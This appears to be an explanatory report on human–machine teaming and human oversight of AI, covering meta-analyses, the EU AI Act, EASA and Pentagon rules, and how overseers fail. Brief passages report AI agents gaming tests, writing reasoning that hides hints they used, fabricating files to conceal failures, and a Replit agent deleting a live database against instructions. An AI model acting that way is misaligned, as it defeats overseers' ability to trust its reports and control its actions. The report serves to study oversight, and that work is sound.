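An agent that writes software with one engineer avoids several of these problems. It answers to one person, and its changes usually sit in a separate copy of the code until the engineer accepts them, so the engineer can take back authority over the code simply by discarding the copy. Discarding the copy does not undo actions outside the code, such as deleting a live database.

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic analysed how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from approving each step (in the loop) to watching and stepping in (on the loop).

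On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. This is close to how a machine teammate should behave, because it hands a decision back to its partner before making a mistake. The figures come from the agent's maker and don't show whether the questions and interruptions came at the right moments.

Work of this kind meets three of the tests for teaming fairly clearly. The engineer needs the code, the agent needs answers about what the engineer wants, and either can hand part of the job to the other. It is less clear that they share a goal. When Anthropic released an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, it reported that the model sometimes wrote code that passed the specific tests without solving the general problem. A teammate would understand that an engineer who asks for passing tests wants working software.

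## What changes between people and machines as machines become more capable?

As machines become more capable, their relationship with people can move from interaction through collaboration to teaming, but capability only partly determines which relationship they have. Coding software, for example, used to do little more than complete the line an engineer was typing, and coding agents now come close to passing all four tests for a team.

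### The case for a ladder

Gao and colleagues grade AI agents on six levels:

| Level | What the agent gains |
|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing; it is a tool without AI |
| L1 | Rules that people wrote for it |
| L2 | Reasoning and decision-making, learned from examples or from rewards |
| L3 | Memory and reflection, built on a language model |
| L4 | The ability to learn by itself and apply what it learned to new situations |
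| L5 | A personality, and the ability to work with other agents |

They think agents will need the social abilities of L5 to match or surpass all-human teams. They also describe three stages in the relationship between people and agents. In coordination, people and agents synchronise their work. In cooperation, they also negotiate when individual and shared goals conflict. In collaboration, the highest stage, they share authority and make decisions together over long periods.

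The ladder is partly right, because a machine needs certain abilities to pass each of the four tests for a team. It cannot show initiative unless it can choose between actions, and it cannot take over a task it is unable to do. The flood-rescue drone, for example, moved up the ladder only because updates gave it new abilities.

However, a machine's ability makes a relationship possible but does not guarantee it. Gao and colleagues call their own scheme technology-centred and want more attention to how people and AI work together at each level. Di Berardino (2026), in *When humans and agents form a collective*, argues that building a property into a machine does not by itself give the team a corresponding one. For example, an agent may record who in the office knows what, but the team benefits only if questions then reach the right person.

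Rathnayake (2026), in *Toward Collaborative AI*, reviewed agents in six fields, including software, healthcare and finance, and found that in all of them agents carry out tasks competently but often struggle to judge when to pause, change strategy or involve a person. If that is right, an agent could get much better at its work without becoming a better partner, and developers would have to work on partnership separately.

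### Relationships chosen for a task

More capable machines don't always get more authority to act alone, because people also consider the consequences of a mistake. Spam filters were hiding emails without human approval long before language models existed, while far more capable software that reads mammograms or plans air battles still leaves the decision to a person. A bad battle plan can lose aircraft, whereas a bad spam filter might hide a newsletter. *AI Enabling Technologies* (Gadepally, Goodwin et al., 2019) listed spam filtering among the few applications suited to autonomous decisions and found that most then-recent AI advances relevant to defence kept a person in or on the loop.

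Several researchers therefore want people to choose the relationship to suit the task. Under the criteria Irons and colleagues offer, routine work on a very large scale favours automation, while uncertainty, high stakes and a need for workers to keep their skills favour keeping a person involved. A long exchange between person and machine may suit new problems that neither can readily solve.

In *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025) assign AI an autonomous, assisting or adversarial role depending on a task's risk and complexity. In the adversarial role, the AI challenges the person, and the ladder has no step for this. Yet one language model, with no change in capability, could fill all three roles in a hospital by sorting appointment requests, helping to draft a discharge letter and looking for reasons why a doctor's diagnosis might be wrong.

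A machine's capability still limits the choice of relationship, because full automation is not sensible for a task the machine does badly. As machines improve, more relationships become workable, and people have to choose among them more often.

### Shneiderman's chart

A single ladder also assumes that whatever the machine gains in independence, the person loses in control. Ben Shneiderman, an American computer scientist, considers this assumption oversimplified and potentially dangerous. He replaces the single scale with a chart that has two axes, one for automation and one for human control. These machines would sit in its four corners:

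| | Low human control | High human control |
|---|---|---|
| **Low automation** | A music box that plays one tune | A drone flown by joystick |
| **High automation** | MCAS on the 737 MAX, as the Lion Air crews met it | A digital camera |

Tong uses the camera to illustrate the combination of high automation and high human control that Shneiderman wants designers to aim for. The camera measures the light and steadies the image automatically, while the photographer keeps immediate and detailed control over the final picture. Shneiderman calls such machines "supertools" and wants engineers to stop describing AI as a teammate. In Tong's account, the teammate metaphor leads designers to make machines imitate human social behaviour and makes it unclear who is responsible.

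The chart shows that more automation need not mean less human control, but it doesn't show that every job allows plenty of both. Photographers see the picture at once and can take another, but a pilot cannot redo a bad landing.

The number of decisions machines make also affects how much control people have. If one operator has six search drones and each makes a choice every ten seconds, the drones make 36 choices a minute, far more than anyone can review. The operator can still firmly control where the drones may go and what they look for, but has almost no control over the individual choices. A single scale of control doesn't capture this difference, which becomes more important as machines make more decisions per minute.

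### An experiment with a more autonomous partner

If a capable machine needs fewer orders, working with it should get easier. In *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) tested this with a simple computer game. A person and a software agent each moved a figure through nine rooms, looking for coloured blocks to deliver in a set order. Neither could see the other, and each saw only the blocks in the room they were in.

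Twenty-four students at Delft University of Technology played the game with the agent at four levels of autonomy:

| Level | What the person could order | What the agent decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single actions, such as entering a room or picking up a block | Nothing |
| 2 | Combined actions, such as going to a room and entering it | Nothing |
| 3 | Finding or delivering a colour | Where to search |
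| 4 | Achieving the goal | Everything, including which block to fetch next |

The researchers programmed the agent never to make a mistake, so that no problems could come from people trusting a faulty machine. They also kept its communication minimal. It reported when it had completed a task, but never what it was about to do.

As autonomy rose, the students found the agent less demanding to manage, but had more trouble telling what it was doing and would do next. At level 4 the two players often carried blocks of the same colour, which wasted effort, and the agent got in the person's way at doorways far more than at any other level. Players lost ten blocks in the whole experiment, five of them at level 4. Most students (63%) said the level 3 team performed best, while 17% chose level 4.

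The evidence on speed is weaker. Average times improved up to a point and then got worse, as predicted, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.20). The researchers also note that 83% of the students were fastest at a level other than 4, but with four levels, about 75% would be expected by chance.

The experiment therefore shows more coordination failures at the highest level of autonomy, but does not establish that teams became slower. It is also a small study of a toy task with a deliberately silent agent. When an agent decides more for itself, its partner needs to hear about more of its decisions. A level 4 agent that announced "I am fetching the red block from room three" might have done best of all, which fits Johnson and colleagues' argument that designers have to build in support for coordination from the beginning.

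Language-model agents show a similar pattern. In *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026) gave an AI agent 38 data-analysis tasks from archaeology. The agent scored 0.71 out of 1 alone, 0.69 or 0.68 with one collaborator, and 0.63 with two. The researchers then had the teams record who knew what and decide whose approval certain actions needed, which raised the three-member teams' score by 0.13, to about 0.76.

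The collaborators were simulated, though, and all ran on the same language model as the agent, so they had instructions to think like specialists but no real expertise. The study is good evidence that extra partners have drawbacks when nobody organises the work, but much weaker evidence about what a real archaeologist would add.

### Complementarity

An arrangement achieves complementarity when a person and a machine together do better than the better of the two would alone. The measure is a subtraction:

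$$C = T - \max(P, M)$$

Here T is the team's score, P is the person's score alone and M is the machine's score alone. A positive C means the pair is worth using, at least on the task as scored. If C is negative, the better of the two should have worked alone.

When a person has the final say over an AI's answers, they can fix some of its errors but can also replace some of its correct answers with wrong ones.

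| AI right alone | Errors repaired | Correct answers spoiled | Team score | Complementarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 4 | 5 | 89 | −1 |
| 90 | 4 | 2 | 92 | +2 |
| 98 | 1 | 2 | 97 | −1 |

In the first two rows the person is equally good at spotting errors, and the difference comes entirely from how often they overrule the AI when it is right. In the last row the AI has improved and makes only two errors, so even a person who corrected both and introduced none could add only two points, compared with a possible ten before.

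The person's mistakes also outweigh their repairs more easily. Someone who repairs 40% of the 90-point AI's errors fixes 4 answers, so they break even if they spoil 4 of its 90 correct answers, or about one in 22. With the 98-point AI, the same person repairs 0.8 errors on average and breaks even if they spoil about one correct answer in 120. To remain useful, they have to be more than five times as careful about leaving correct answers alone.

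People can therefore contribute less as the machine improves, but how quickly this happens depends on which errors remain. If the remaining errors are easy for a person to see, such as a scan filed under another patient's name, the person may catch them without changing anything else. If they are cases that everyone finds hard, the person will mostly be guessing. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) adds that human and machine judgements may be correlated because both rely on the same literature and data.

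The formula also counts every case equally, so the overall effect can be good even when the score is −1. Saving a life by correcting one error matters more than making two correct answers wrong, if those mistakes lead only to an unnecessary blood test.

### What the experiments found

The best-known evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Together they gave 370 effect sizes, expressed as Hedges' g, which states a difference in standard deviations. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

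| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Person with AI, against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person was stronger alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was stronger alone | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but on average the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. Whether the person or the AI was better alone explains much of this. Vaccaro and colleagues cite a study by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design for different tasks. In classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%, which is 9 points better than people alone. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI again 73% and the two together 69%, which is 4 points worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also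 better at knowing when to overrule the machine.

These experiments mostly tested older kinds of AI. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's input, so the result applies more to that arrangement than to people and machines in general. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the analysis found no overall effect in either direction when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023.

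Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data. They report 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35).

The larger loss shows that the problem has persisted despite the change in technology. It doesn't prove that the problem has got worse, because the uncertainty ranges of the two analyses overlap, and leaving out unusual experiments reduces the new figure to −0.20. The newer analysis accepts only peer-reviewed studies, which take time to appear, so it probably under-represents the newest models. That would tend to understate how often the AI is the stronger partner.

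Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes come with a score for the AI alone. Most research on working with generative AI therefore can't show whether people and AI together do better than either would alone. The MASAI trial has the same gap, because it had no group in which software alone read the women's mammograms.

A few studies in medicine have compared people alone, the model alone and the two together. In a randomised trial from 2024, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who used it gained almost none of its advantage. In a later experiment by Everett and colleagues, clinicians improved with a model but still scored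 below the model alone.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) put part of the blame on the experiments in their reply to the 2024 analysis, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They found that participants were told whether their answers were right in only 10 of the analysis's 74 papers. Without that feedback, people have little chance to learn when to rely on the machine.

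In experiments where the AI explained its advice, people and AI working together tended to outperform the better of the two alone when participants got feedback (g = 0.3), and clearly did worse when they did not (g = −0.31). The positive result is uncertain because its range includes zero. No study deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between the experiments may explain the gap. Feedback is still a plausible explanation, and it would be easy to test.

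Feedback has limits, though. In three studies with detailed enough data, Berger and colleagues found that participants learned to follow an AI that was better than they were, provided they had informative signals to learn from. In the 100-case example, this would stop people from replacing the AI's correct answers with wrong ones and bring the team up to the AI's 90 correct answers. To get past 90, they would also have to learn which 10 of the AI's answers were wrong.

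People and machines may gain more by dividing the work. In most of these experiments, the person and the machine each did the whole task, and the final result came from one of them. The 2026 analysis found better results when they handled different parts of the work, whether compared with people alone or with the better partner. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test in new experiments, since the studies that divided the work may differ in other ways. The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments that divided the work, with a small gain that could easily have been due to chance.

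### Goals, context and accountability

Many researchers respond that a score on 100 cases doesn't measure what people contribute, which is to set the goals, understand the context and take responsibility for the result. Gao and colleagues hold this view even about the most capable agents.

The argument about goals is the strongest, because someone has to decide what counts as a right answer before anyone can measure a machine's accuracy. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) accordingly warns about human contributions only on decision tasks that people can evaluate and at which the AI is already stronger. Whether a family would accept a riskier treatment for the chance of an earlier return home can't be checked against an answer key. But people contribute goals mostly before the machine starts work, so the argument doesn't justify overruling the machine's answers afterwards.

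Overruling a machine can be justified when a person knows something it doesn't. A doctor may know that a patient cannot swallow tablets, while the software has only the test results. The doctor's advantage lasts only until the software gets that information, which may happen when the hospital adds it to the patient's record. People keep this advantage longest where they learn things that nobody writes down.

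Accountability is a reason to have a person in charge even when that person doesn't improve performance. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) recognise that law, ethics or safety may rule out full automation. In such cases the useful comparison is between the person with the machine and the person alone, and the results of that comparison are good. But accountability does not require a veto over every case. A hospital director can answer for the choice of a system, the tests it passed and the limits on its use without reading a single scan. Giving someone the final word on each case only to have someone to blame may reduce accuracy without protecting anyone.

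### End state or stage

Frameworks that arrange human-machine relationships in levels differ on which belongs at the top. Gao and colleagues put the collaborating agent at the top. *From Prompts to Context* (2026) puts partnership in the middle, between AI as a tool and AI as an autonomous agent that receives little more than goals, limits and criteria for success. EASA's scheme also places teaming below its Level 3, in which the machine decides.

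The definition of a team supports the middle position for any fixed task. The flood-rescue drone asks its operator about faint heat signals because the operator judges them better. If an update makes the drone the better judge, it no longer needs to ask. Once it can also search and map alone, it needs nothing from the operator between the order and the result. The more capable drone is no longer a teammate, because only the operator still depends on the other. Their relationship is then much like the one between a lift and its passenger, or like level 4 of the block game, where a single command was enough.

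As machines take over a task, however, people may move to a larger one where the machine again depends on them. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, expect this may happen in AI research, where people could shift towards verifying that AI systems have designed and run experiments correctly. But they point out that researchers who no longer do the hands-on work may lose the detailed understanding they need to find errors, so the new role may be hard to sustain.

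Machines can also continue to need people when the result depends on what somebody wants. An agent drafting a wedding speech will need to ask about the couple, however well it writes. This is closer to collaboration than to teaming because the person directs the work and has no reason to take over half of it.

People may deliberately keep doing part of a task themselves, for example so that they can still do it if the machine fails. This has a disadvantage when the machine is better, but its size depends on how the work is arranged. A hospital could have its radiologists read a share of the scans unaided and then compare their answers with the software's. They would keep their skills and get the feedback that most experiments left out, and their practice readings would not have to overrule a correct answer from the software.

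## Does a human overseer keep a machine under control?

A human overseer who doesn't improve a machine's average performance may still be useful if they stop its worst mistakes. European and American rules rely on overseers to do this. Most of the requirements in these rules concern what the machine must allow the overseer to do, but experiments show that people often fail to do those things.

### The EU AI Act

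The EU AI Act sets requirements for AI uses it classes as high-risk, such as ranking job applicants. Article 14 requires suppliers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Suppliers can build in safeguards or specify measures for the organisation that uses the system. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five abilities overseers must have, "as appropriate and proportionate". The examples below apply them to a recruiter whose software ranks applicants.

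| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that it handles career breaks badly, and notice if it suddenly rejects far more people |
| (b) Stay aware of automation bias | Remember that a low rank can make a good CV look worse |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Know that a score of 70 is not a 70% chance of doing the job well |
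| (d) Decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it | Interview somebody the software ranked last |
| (e) Intervene, or halt the system in a safe state | Stop it before it sends out rejections |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it when AI identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. For other AI systems, the article does not specify how much checking is enough.

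None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. The amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate.

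### EASA's proposal for aviation

The Act applies to aircraft through the EU's aviation law, which Article 108 of the Act amends. That change has applied since 27 July 2026, according to the amended *Article 113*. EASA, the aviation regulator, had already begun turning the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into detailed aviation specifications, which it published in November 2025 as Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07.

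The trade news site Unmanned Airspace reported that the proposal covers AI assistance (Level 1) and human-AI teaming (Level 2), and gives guidance on human factors, ethics and evidence that the AI is reliable. EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to add this general framework to the rules for each branch of aviation.

In its September conference paper, EASA wrote that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It listed training, responsibility, alerting, override and recovery as parts of a workable human role, and suggested that regulators ask whether the role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. This goes further than Article 14, since a recruiter could have all five abilities the article lists but too little time to use them, for example with 2,000 applications to check by Friday.

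The same paper suggests that an AI tool may need no formal qualification if a person fully and independently verifies its output. A maintenance program could then be used without qualification because a mechanic checks its results. If the mechanic has stopped reading them closely, neither the program nor its output has been properly checked.

### The US weapons directive

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every shot, and a commander may exercise that judgment when deciding where and when to use a weapon.

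DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the Pentagon's main definitions. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further input, though some designs let an operator override it.

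Both kinds of weapon need an interface that shows trained operators what they must do, what the system will do and how to switch its functions off. The weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator.

New autonomous weapons generally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are operator-supervised weapons that defend a base or crewed vehicle against very fast or massed attacks, provided they target equipment. Supervisors of these defensive weapons have almost no time to intervene. Exempting them is defensible because an incoming missile is a fairly clear target, but the protection then comes almost entirely from the narrow task rather than the supervisor.

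In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The 2023 version appears to be the latest public one. In *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Liang (2026) reported that "appropriate levels" of judgment had never been clearly defined. A Senate committee tried to define the phrase in its draft defence bill, which would require human supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, fail-safes for manual control, monitoring data, and records of how the system selected targets. Liang described the bill's path through Congress as uncertain.

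People also disagree about which machines the directive should cover, since it excludes systems that are not weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as an autonomous weapon in its own right. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) also calls for updated definitions.

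### Operator rules applied to teams

| Rule | Relationship it fits best | Where it fits a team badly |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | Interaction, and collaboration where a person decides each case | Stopping the machine also stops work that the person depends on |
| NPA 2025-07 | Collaboration and teaming | One person supervising many machines, which EASA puts in Level 3 |
| Directive 3000.09 | Interaction | A target that the machine proposes and the person accepts |

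A stop button is enough for a lift, because a stationary lift is safe and nobody else has to do its job. But if the flood-rescue drone hovers on command while it is responsible for mapping the passable streets, the boats lose their map, and nothing in Article 14 requires the drone to report which streets it has already mapped. The article also does little for an operator who can't watch the machine's part of the job while doing their own.

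The weapons directive classifies a weapon by who selected the target. If a drone wingman proposes a target and the pilot accepts it in two seconds while evading a missile, the pilot has formally selected it. The weapon therefore probably counts as semi-autonomous and doesn't need the senior review, even though software did most of the selecting.

### Five conditions for stopping a machine

Suppose an AI agent is about to delete the wrong customer records. To prevent this, its supervisor must be paying attention, have information showing which records will go, and be skilled enough to see that they are the wrong ones. The supervisor also needs the authority to stop the agent, and enough time to do so. All five conditions must hold at once, so the chance of success is a product:

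$$P = p_{\text{attention}} \times p_{\text{information}} \times p_{\text{skill}} \times p_{\text{authority}} \times p_{\text{time}}$$

If each of the five conditions holds 90% of the time, given that the ones before it hold, the overseer succeeds 59% of the time. A perfect stop button raises this only to 66%. An overseer who is attentive 30% of the time succeeds at most 30% of the time, however good everything else is. Article 14 mostly addresses information, skill and authority, and sets no requirement for how much time an overseer has.

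The head of US Army Cyber Command said in October that an AI agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). Six months is about 130 working days. If checking the work took a tenth as long as the officer took to do it, two days of agent output would take 13 days to check, so one agent would keep six or seven reviewers busy. The command says it keeps a human in the loop for all agent work, with daily check-ins, while a governance board decides which tasks agents may do unsupervised. At that speed, the board's decisions probably matter more than the check-ins.

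An overseer may lack the information needed to control an agent, because agents produce more text than anyone can read and their explanations can be misleading. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic slipped hints into test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so newer ones may do better. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) adds that agents sometimes conceal failures, for example by fabricating files. An overseer therefore needs a record of what the agent did as well as the agent's own account.

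Expertise helps overseers, but it is not enough. In the mammography experiment, even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the grades wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers took a coding agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do, and assumed that code that passed its tests was correct.

In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database after he had told it to change nothing. He had the authority to forbid the deletion, but the agent still had the access it needed to carry it out. Replit then began separating test databases from live ones, which works whether or not an agent follows instructions.

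Overseers may also hesitate to use the authority they have. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2025) describes a study in which 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one programmed to be fair. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI.

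A person can watch a machine closely and still fail to intervene. In a Volvo experiment described in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor and colleagues, 2018), 76 drivers supervised a highly reliable, partly automated car on a test track for half an hour before it failed to avoid a stationary car or a bag. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, yet 21 crashed while looking at the object. Explicit instructions about the car's limits did not prevent the crashes. Making people aware of automation bias, as Article 14 requires, is therefore unlikely to be enough.

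Reviewers also miss more errors when errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked people to find objects in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the objects when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

Suppose a person reviewed an agent's work the same way, and the agent improved from 100 errors per 1,000 actions to 10. The reviewer would miss 3 errors instead of 16, so the work would be safer. But the reviewer would catch only 7 errors instead of 84, and would still have to read all 1,000 actions to find them.

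As users of Anthropic's coding agent gain experience, they approve fewer steps one by one and interrupt more often, seemingly to ration their attention.

### Does supervising agents wear down the supervisor?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that these problems get worse with use and that "oversight degrades the overseer". No test can cover every action a flexible agent might take, so somebody has to supervise it while it runs. This is usually the user, who is also trying to get a job done and soon tires of answering approval prompts. The user also practises the task less and becomes less able to judge the agent's work, as Bainbridge observed of plant operators.

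Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop, which they do not measure. Developers use signals such as user approval to train and evaluate agents. If tired users approve any plan that reads smoothly, training may favour smooth, oversimplified plans, which are harder to check.

There is better evidence that people lose skills they hand over to machines. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it to spot growths. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of these examinations before and 22.4% after. The study did not assign doctors at random, so other changes may explain part of the drop.

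People can also fail to learn a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI help. On a quiz afterwards, those with AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on debugging, the skill a supervisor of coding agents probably needs most. Liang reports that the US Senate committee's draft defence bill would also have the Pentagon assess how AI affects essential combat skills.

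None of these studies followed people supervising agents over months. There is good evidence that using AI can weaken the underlying skills, but the claim that supervising agents weakens the ability to supervise them is still an inference. Experienced users of Anthropic's agent interrupt it more often, which may mean that some people get better at supervising.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts. This is convincing when an agent deletes a database, but less so when it writes code in a separate copy, because an engineer can judge that code and throw it away much like a search result. They answer the objection that better-trained agents will need less supervision by arguing that training on human approval inherits the weaknesses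 of the people approving.

They propose six kinds of remedy:

| Remedy | Example | Condition it mainly supports |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Users record their own view before seeing the agent's | Attention |
| Decision design | The agent asks only about consequential actions and groups related changes for review | Time |
| Behavioural monitoring | Managers plant known errors and see whether the overseer catches them; auditors compare the agent's summaries with its logs | Attention, information |
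| Training | Overseers regularly do the task without AI | Skill |
| Scheduling | Breaks, rotation and shared shifts | Attention |
| Role design | The overseer has the right expertise, no output targets and no stake in approving | Skill, authority |

Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining safeguards, and note that breaks, planted errors and audits still work when the overseer's judgement is failing. They concede that users may dislike friction and that monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance. Separating roles is hard with coding agents because the engineer who approves the code also wants it finished. A second reviewer would solve that but would use up some of the time the agent saved.

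### The moral crumple zone

When oversight fails, the overseer is often the easiest person to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies the social effects of technology, called this the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. In a passage that The Straits Times quotes, Elish wrote that a person in a complex automated system may similarly become a component that "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities" when the system malfunctions.

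In 2018 a self-driving test car run by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and an alert sounded only 0.2 seconds before the crash. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, while Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

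Vasquez was at fault, and the NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for weak safety management and for doing too little about automation complacency, the loss of vigilance that reliable machines produce. Uber had assigned one person to watch a machine that seldom needed intervention, which made a lapse like this likely. The Volvo experiment suggests that some drivers would have reacted too late even if they had been watching the road.

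The five conditions help divide the blame. An overseer who had enough time, information, skill and authority, and approved something harmful without looking, bears much of the blame. If ordinary people would usually fail in the same position, more of the blame belongs to whoever designed or staffed the job.

The AI Act could make it harder to divide responsibility for automation bias between suppliers and the organisations that use their systems. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* examines how unevenly the Act splits it. A supplier might argue that a warning in the manual was enough, and leave the user to explain why they followed bad advice.

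### Oversight that works better

Some professions have made supervision more reliable. Airlines train pilots in how each mode of the automation works and can fail, and encourage them to fly by hand occasionally, a practice Bainbridge also recommended.

Experiments support some of the other remedies. People who had to form their own judgement before seeing a machine's advice relied less on that advice when it was wrong. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to help people find rare objects, and most failed. Short practice sessions with many targets and full feedback did work, and the benefit lasted when people returned to searching for rare targets. Airports do something similar when they project images of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage.

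A second machine can also help the overseer. Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a language model to criticise code. Reviewers working with it caught about as many bugs as the model did alone, and reported fewer nonexistent ones. But the overseer then relies on another machine, which may miss the same errors as the first.

These were short experiments on single tasks, so an organisation still has to test its own overseers. Suppose it plants 50 harmful actions in an agent's ordinary work without warning the reviewers, and they stop 20. The reviewers catch about 40% of such actions, or between 28% and 54% allowing for chance. That may be acceptable for mistakes that somebody can undo the next day. For irreversible ones, the organisation needs a safeguard that works even if nobody notices the problem, such as Replit's separate databases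 or the system that pulls an F-16 out of a dive.

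## Can a teaming relationship be designed?

Separate databases and automatic recoveries limit the harm a machine can do, but they don't make it cooperate well with people. Engineers have developed methods for building machines that do since at least the early 2000s, though other researchers think the aim is mistaken.

### Ten challenges for a team player

In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) started from how people work together. They argued that partners enter a usually unspoken agreement, the Basic Compact, in which each commits to the shared goal, sometimes at the expense of their own goals, and warns the others before dropping out. A driver rushing someone to hospital, for example, may switch on the emergency blinkers to warn others that the car will no longer behave as they expect.

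Partners must also be able to predict and redirect each other, and they need common ground, meaning shared knowledge and assumptions. Showing everyone the same information may not be enough to establish common ground. Klein and colleagues watched an Army exercise in which an important change appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander couldn't tell whether one of his staff had seen it, so he called that person to check.

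They drew ten challenges for machines from these requirements. The table groups the challenges and applies them to the flood-rescue drone that chooses its own search areas.

| Group | Challenges | What the drone would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing to work together | Keep to the compact; negotiate goals; treat plans as open to change | Report that it can't finish a search; raise the problem when its battery won't cover two districts |
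| Understanding each other | Model what partners intend; be predictable and predict others; show its status and intentions; read others' signals | Announce its next area; notice that the operator has stopped answering |
| Steering | Accept direction | Change course on a short order; respect a new no-fly zone at once |
| Saving effort | Direct attention to what matters; keep the cost of coordination down | Report a collapsed bridge, but not every empty roof |

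Some of these demands conflict. A drone that keeps adapting to its operator's habits becomes harder to predict, and Klein and colleagues thought operators might then be reluctant to adapt to it. Announcing every move would make the drone predictable again, but it would also take up the operator's attention.

Simple rules are bad at directing an operator's attention. An autopilot can silently compensate for ice on one wing until it has almost no control left, much as the controller masks a clogged cooling pipe. Designers usually add an alarm that sounds at a fixed threshold. Klein and colleagues wrote that these alarms tend to sound too early or too late because a fixed threshold takes no account of the situation.

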